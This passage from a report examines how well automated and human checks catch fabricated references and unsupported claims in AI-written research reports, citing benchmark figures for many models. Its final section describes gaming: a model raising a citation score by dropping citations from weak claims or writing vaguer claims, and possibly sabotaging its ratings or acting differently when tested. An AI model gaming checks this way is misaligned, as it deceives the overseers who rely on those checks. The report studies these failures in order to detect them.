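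Human spot checks can test whether the author's sources support the claims, and authors cannot predict which references an editor will choose. Spot checks are much better at catching common faults than rare ones. If a manuscript has 80 references and two are fabricated, a random sample of five has only a 12% chance of including either. If 8% of citing claims contain a major error, the average in medical audits, a sample of five claims has a 34% chance of including one. If 40% do, the chance is 92%. An editor could improve these odds by choosing the claims that the paper's conclusions depend on and asking the author for the supporting passage in each source.

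Sakai and colleagues point out that conferences often cannot tell whether authors made the changes reviewers asked for. A fabricated reference can therefore stay in the paper even after a reviewer has spotted it, unless someone checks the final version.

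## Whether the same checks can oversee the output of AI systems

AI systems write far more than people can read. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports an average of 113 web addresses per answer from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in "deep research" mode, in which the model searches the web repeatedly and then writes a long report. According to *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), a specialist can need hours to verify one difficult claim in such a report. One possible solution is to have programs check all of the output and people review only what the programs flag.

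Four features make this division of labour practical for references:

- A bibliography consists of separate items, so a program knows what to check.
- Publishers and libraries keep a record of which works exist, and the author does not control it.
- A lookup costs far less than writing the paper.
- A person can often confirm a fabricated reference quickly, for example by opening the volume in which it supposedly appeared.

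Other AI output has some of these features but rarely all of them.

### References and links that models supply

The easiest case for these checks is a list of references written by a language model. Xu and colleagues tested 13 models and found that the share of invalid references ranged from 14% for DeepSeek to 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan. Naser's *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* reports a range of 11.4% to 56.8% across ten models. With a looser matching threshold, which accepts many real papers with imperfect details, the range falls to 9.3% to 23.8%.

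Automated flags are much more reliable on model-written references than on those in published papers. Xu and colleagues examined 400 model-written references that their program had rejected and found that 392 (98%) were invalid, whereas only 29% of the program's flags in conference papers were correct. About half of the models' references were invalid, so false flags made up a small share of all flags. This difference in reliability will shrink as models produce fewer invalid references.

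Comparing answers from several models also helps, and two models are often enough. Naser found a match for 87.4% of the titles that two models suggested and 95.6% of those that three or more suggested. Repeating the question to a single model had a similar effect, with matches for 88.9% of the titles that came up at least twice in three attempts and 28.6% of those that came up once. Invented titles vary from one answer to the next while famous papers recur, so the method also discards real papers that are little known.

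These results are already dated. The models that Xu and colleagues tested came out between December 2024 and September 2025, and Naser tested models of a similar age. But newer models are not always better. In Naser's test, the rate for OpenAI's small models fell from 45.3% (GPT-4o-mini) to 11.4% (GPT-5-mini), while the rate for Anthropic's rose from 48.8% (Haiku 3.5) to 56.8% (Haiku 4.5).

Models with web search usually cite web addresses. Rao and colleagues tested whether the addresses cited by ten models and research agents opened a page. If an address failed, they looked for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a public web archive, and counted the address as hallucinated if they found none. The rates ranged from 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 13.3% for Gemini's deep research mode, with OpenAI's deep research mode at 3.5%. Rao and colleagues call these rates lower bounds, but the archive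 does not hold every page, so some addresses counted as hallucinated may once have worked.

They then gave three models a short program that runs the same check, so that the models could correct their links before answering. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The true shares may be slightly higher, because another breakdown in the same paper lists 1.8% of GPT-5.1's links as hallucinated alone. The program also could not classify 10% to 20% of the links, often because a website blocked it. GPT-5-nano, a smaller model, ran the check but kept proposing addresses that the program had already flagged, and 7.5% of its final links were dead.

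### Whether AI-written reports match their sources

A citation's link can work even when the page does not support the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested both the links and the support for claims in reports that 14 models wrote to answer research questions. A program extracted each sentence with its citations and checked the links. A language model then judged whether each page was on topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. The table shows results for six of the models.

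| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The figures in the last column are probably too low. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the program applied it to every earlier sentence in the passage that had no citation of its own. It also judged each cited page separately, so a sentence that needed two sources together would fail against both. Even so, the comparison shows how little a link check can reveal, since GPT-5.4 had the best links of the six models but the second-lowest support.

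The share of cited claims that were supported also fell as the models did more research. For GPT-5.4, it fell from 79% with a limit of two tool calls, such as searches, to 17% with a limit of 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58%. Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload. But a model that has read more may also write more sentences that combine several sources, and this test would tend to mark those as unsupported.

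*DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of commercial research agents, found citation accuracy of 40% to 80%. It also used a language model as judge, and the model's verdicts correlated at only 0.62 with those of human annotators. The audits of medical publications, in which people did the checking, found that 16.9% of citing claims were wrong in some way. The methods differ too much for an exact comparison, but research agents in these tests probably misstated their sources more often than medical authors do.

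In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced where such errors arise in research agents. These agents usually have several parts, including some that search and summarise and an orchestrator that assembles the report. The researchers compared what each part wrote with the material it had received. In three open-source systems, parts that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of the sampled sentences, while the other parts had error rates of 17% to 93%.

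In Nvidia's AI-Q system, 85% of the errors in the final report came from the orchestrator. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were claims that its material did not support, and the rest were citation mistakes. Hirsch and colleagues then told the orchestrator not to use uncited information and gave it original excerpts instead of summaries. The share of claims with adequate citations rose by five percentage points, and report quality did not fall. The judge, GPT-5 mini, agreed with human annotators on 76% of a sample of 50 sentences, so an individual verdict can easily be wrong.

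### Agents4Science

The Agents4Science conference, held online in October 2025, applied several of these checks to papers whose main authors were AI systems. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* that a program searched the web for every reference in the 253 complete submissions. It matched every reference in 111 papers (44%) and flagged at least one in each of the other 142. Some flags were probably false, since a false positive rate of 2% per reference would be enough to flag 45% of papers with 30 genuine references. But some human co-authors also complained of hallucinated references.

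Three language models reviewed every submission and found some clear contradictions. In one paper, a statistic was 0.0148 in the text but 0.005 in the table. In another, all three models flagged a mismatch between the abstract and the paper's content.

The models agreed less about quality. On a scale from 1 to 6, GPT-5 gave an average score of 2.30 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 4.23. Human experts also scored the 79 papers that the models rated highest. GPT-5's scores differed from theirs by 0.91 points on average, and Gemini's by 2.73. Gemini's review described one paper as groundbreaking and technically flawless, while the human reviewer suspected its authors of reporting only favourable results. An editor can verify a mismatch between text and table in seconds, but has no comparable way to check a favourable overall verdict.

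### Claims that no index covers

Zhao and colleagues doubt that success with references will carry over to other AI output. They consider references among the easiest things to verify, and science the field best equipped to verify them, because it has large indexes, strict citation customs and several layers of review. No index lists the true claims in a policy memo or a clinical note. If fabricated references go undetected even in science, other errors probably go undetected more often elsewhere.

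Checking other claims also costs much more than checking references. A source that supports a claim may itself be outdated or disputed, so Huang and colleagues built a program, DeepFact-Eval, that searches the wider literature. With GPT-4.1, it cost $1.16 per claim, or $0.21 if it checked related claims in groups of ten. A report with 300 claims would cost about $350 to check one claim at a time, or $63 in groups. Russinovich and colleagues spent $0.04 checking all the references in a paper.

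DeepFact-Eval's verdicts matched the expert labels for 83.4% of claims. This figure is probably too high, because the experts had revised their labels after reading verdicts from versions of the same program.

Developers can answer part of Zhao and colleagues' objection by making AI systems keep better records. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that a research agent should link every key claim to its evidence. Human authors rarely record everything they read before writing a sentence, but a developer can store all the material an AI agent received. Hirsch and colleagues used such records to compare a sentence with the input to one part of the system instead of with hundreds of full documents. Programs can provide an outside test for some other output, for example by running code or verifying a formal proof.

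These records are less useful for forecasts and recommendations, which go beyond what any document contains. Checking claims one at a time also fails to show what a report leaves out, because every sentence in a one-sided report could be true and have a sound citation. Venkit and colleagues asked research agents about contested issues and counted an answer as one-sided unless it included points both for and against the view implied in the question. By this measure, 54.7% of the answers from GPT-5's deep research mode and 94.8% of those from Microsoft Copilot's equivalent were one-sided.

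### Whether the checker makes the writer's mistakes

If one language model checks another, both may make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that shared errors were more common among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If that continues, AI checkers will become less independent as people rely on them more.

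Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much this reduces the value of a panel of AI judges. The average correlation between the errors of any two of their ten judges was 0.21. A standard formula converts such a correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges:

independent judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

For ten judges, this gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, which agrees with the paper's result. More judges of the same kind would add little, because the number cannot exceed 1/0.21, or about 4.8.

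Naser found that agreement between models is strong evidence that a reference is real, but agreement between judges is weaker evidence that a source supports a claim. Models can invent a reference in countless ways, so two models rarely invent the same one. A judge deciding whether a source supports a claim has only two or three possible answers, so two judges that are both wrong will often agree. Even for references, agreement is weaker evidence if the models are closely related. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano shared 54% of their combined titles, compared with 15% to 25% for most pairs.

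A second AI judge of a different type may not catch the first one's errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared two types, language models and decision models, on scoring text against set criteria. The language models repeated nearly all the errors that one decision model made with confidence. Some of these may not have been errors, since the human raters who supplied the correct answers sometimes disagreed with each other.

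Language models can also be poor judges of references. Xu and colleagues gave 13 models 100 references, half of them valid, and the models averaged 38% accuracy even with web search switched on. The best model, Baidu's ERNIE, reached 56% by rejecting all 50 invalid references and 44 of the 50 valid ones. The average was well below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that the references were unusually misleading or that something was wrong with the test. The models may also have answered from memory, since Shi and colleagues found that commercial models did not always search when told to.

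An ordinary reference checker looks up citations in an index, so it largely avoids sharing the errors of the AI system that wrote the text. An AI judge can gain some of this independence if it must base its verdict on evidence the writing system did not produce, such as a database record, a passage copied from the source or the result of running the code. The judge may still misread a passage, but its verdict is less likely to depend on a factual error that both systems learned.

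Hossain and colleagues also recommend testing AI judges on a small set of trusted examples to estimate the judges' accuracy and find mistakes they share. The examples need to match the task. Zhang and colleagues describe SurGE, a test of AI-written literature surveys. Its developers compared its scores for content and structure with expert rankings, but that comparison does not show whether its separate judgements about citations are accurate.

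### What people add to an AI critic

People can correct a checker only where their judgement is more accurate than its output. OpenAI's CriticGPT, a model trained to criticise the output of other models, outperformed individual people, but people who worked with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites this result as a reason to study how people and AI should divide the work.

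Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested fact-checking on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker with web search judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, while the majority verdict of several people who were not fact-checking specialists was right for 80.6%. The AI judged each sentence 50 times, and the team measured its confidence as the share of runs that agreed. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3%. Using the human verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

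Accuracy rose further, to 91.3%, when people could see the AI's search results and the passages it had selected. Also showing them its reasoning and verdict helped when the AI was right but made them significantly less accurate when it was wrong. With practice, people became much more accurate without assistance, and by a later round seeing the evidence no longer helped. In that round, showing them the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, reduced their accuracy.

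This arrangement does not correct the mistakes the AI makes with high confidence. At 91.3% accuracy, about 167 of the 1,918 sentences still had the wrong verdict. The published figures imply that about 125 of those were among the 1,638 sentences that nobody reviewed because the AI's confidence was high.

Huang and colleagues found a similar limit with specialists. They asked researchers with PhD-level expertise to check claims in AI-written reports on their own subjects. Among these claims, they hid 143 with known answers, including 120 with planted errors. Working alone, the specialists judged 87 of the 143 correctly (60.8%). Marking every claim as unsupported would have been correct 84% of the time, so the specialists must have accepted many false claims.

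The specialists then reviewed the verdicts and evidence of an AI agent that had checked the same claims. The table gives the results of the first round, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Specialist's first verdict | AI agent's verdict | Claims | Specialist right after the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
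| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

After the review, the specialists were right about 115 claims, compared with 87 on their own and 104 for the agent, because they accepted most of its good corrections and rejected most of its bad ones. Two more rounds with stronger agents raised their accuracy to 90.9%. But in the first round they corrected none of the 16 claims that they and the agent had both got wrong. The procedure sends a claim back for review only when the agent disagrees with the current label, so it misses errors that the specialists and the agent share.

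People could estimate how common such errors are by checking a random sample of the output that the program passed. If they found no errors in 300 claims, they could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about 1%. But they would need time and good evidence for each claim, because the specialists' first results show that expertise alone is not enough.

### Training against the checker

A developer can also use a checker's verdicts to train the model that writes. This may make the model more accurate, or it may only teach it to produce text that passes the check. Kalai and colleagues describe an example of the second outcome, in which tests reward guessing. Jain and colleagues warn more generally that unreliable human feedback can reward answers that look good but mislead.

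There is little direct evidence on training AI systems against citation checkers, but existing tests show how a score can improve without the output becoming more reliable. Zhang and colleagues point out that AutoSurvey, a system that writes literature surveys, has a measure of citation support that counts only sentences that already have a citation. A model could raise that score by removing the citations from its weakest claims.

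Rao and colleagues' results may be partly due to GPT-5.1 citing less, which is an easy way to have fewer dead links. It cited an average of 46 web addresses per question in their main test but only 11 when it had the link checker. The two set-ups differed, so the checker may not have caused the whole drop. A model trained on a support check might likewise make its claims so vague that almost any source would support them.

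The risk is smallest where output that passes the check is almost always correct. A model that learns to cite only works with an accurate index record has largely stopped fabricating references, whatever its training rewarded. It could still cite real works for claims they do not support, so training would also need to reward citations that support their claims. The checker's errors matter much more when it judges support.

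A developer could detect gaming by keeping a second checker and a set of expert-labelled claims out of training. If the model's score rises on the training checker but not on these two, the model has probably learned to exploit the training checker's weaknesses. The developer should also track how many specific claims and citations the model produces, because it could raise its score by producing fewer. These precautions assume that the model behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. Jain and colleagues warn that more advanced systems might deliberately sabotage the rating process, which is one of their reasons for keeping people involved.
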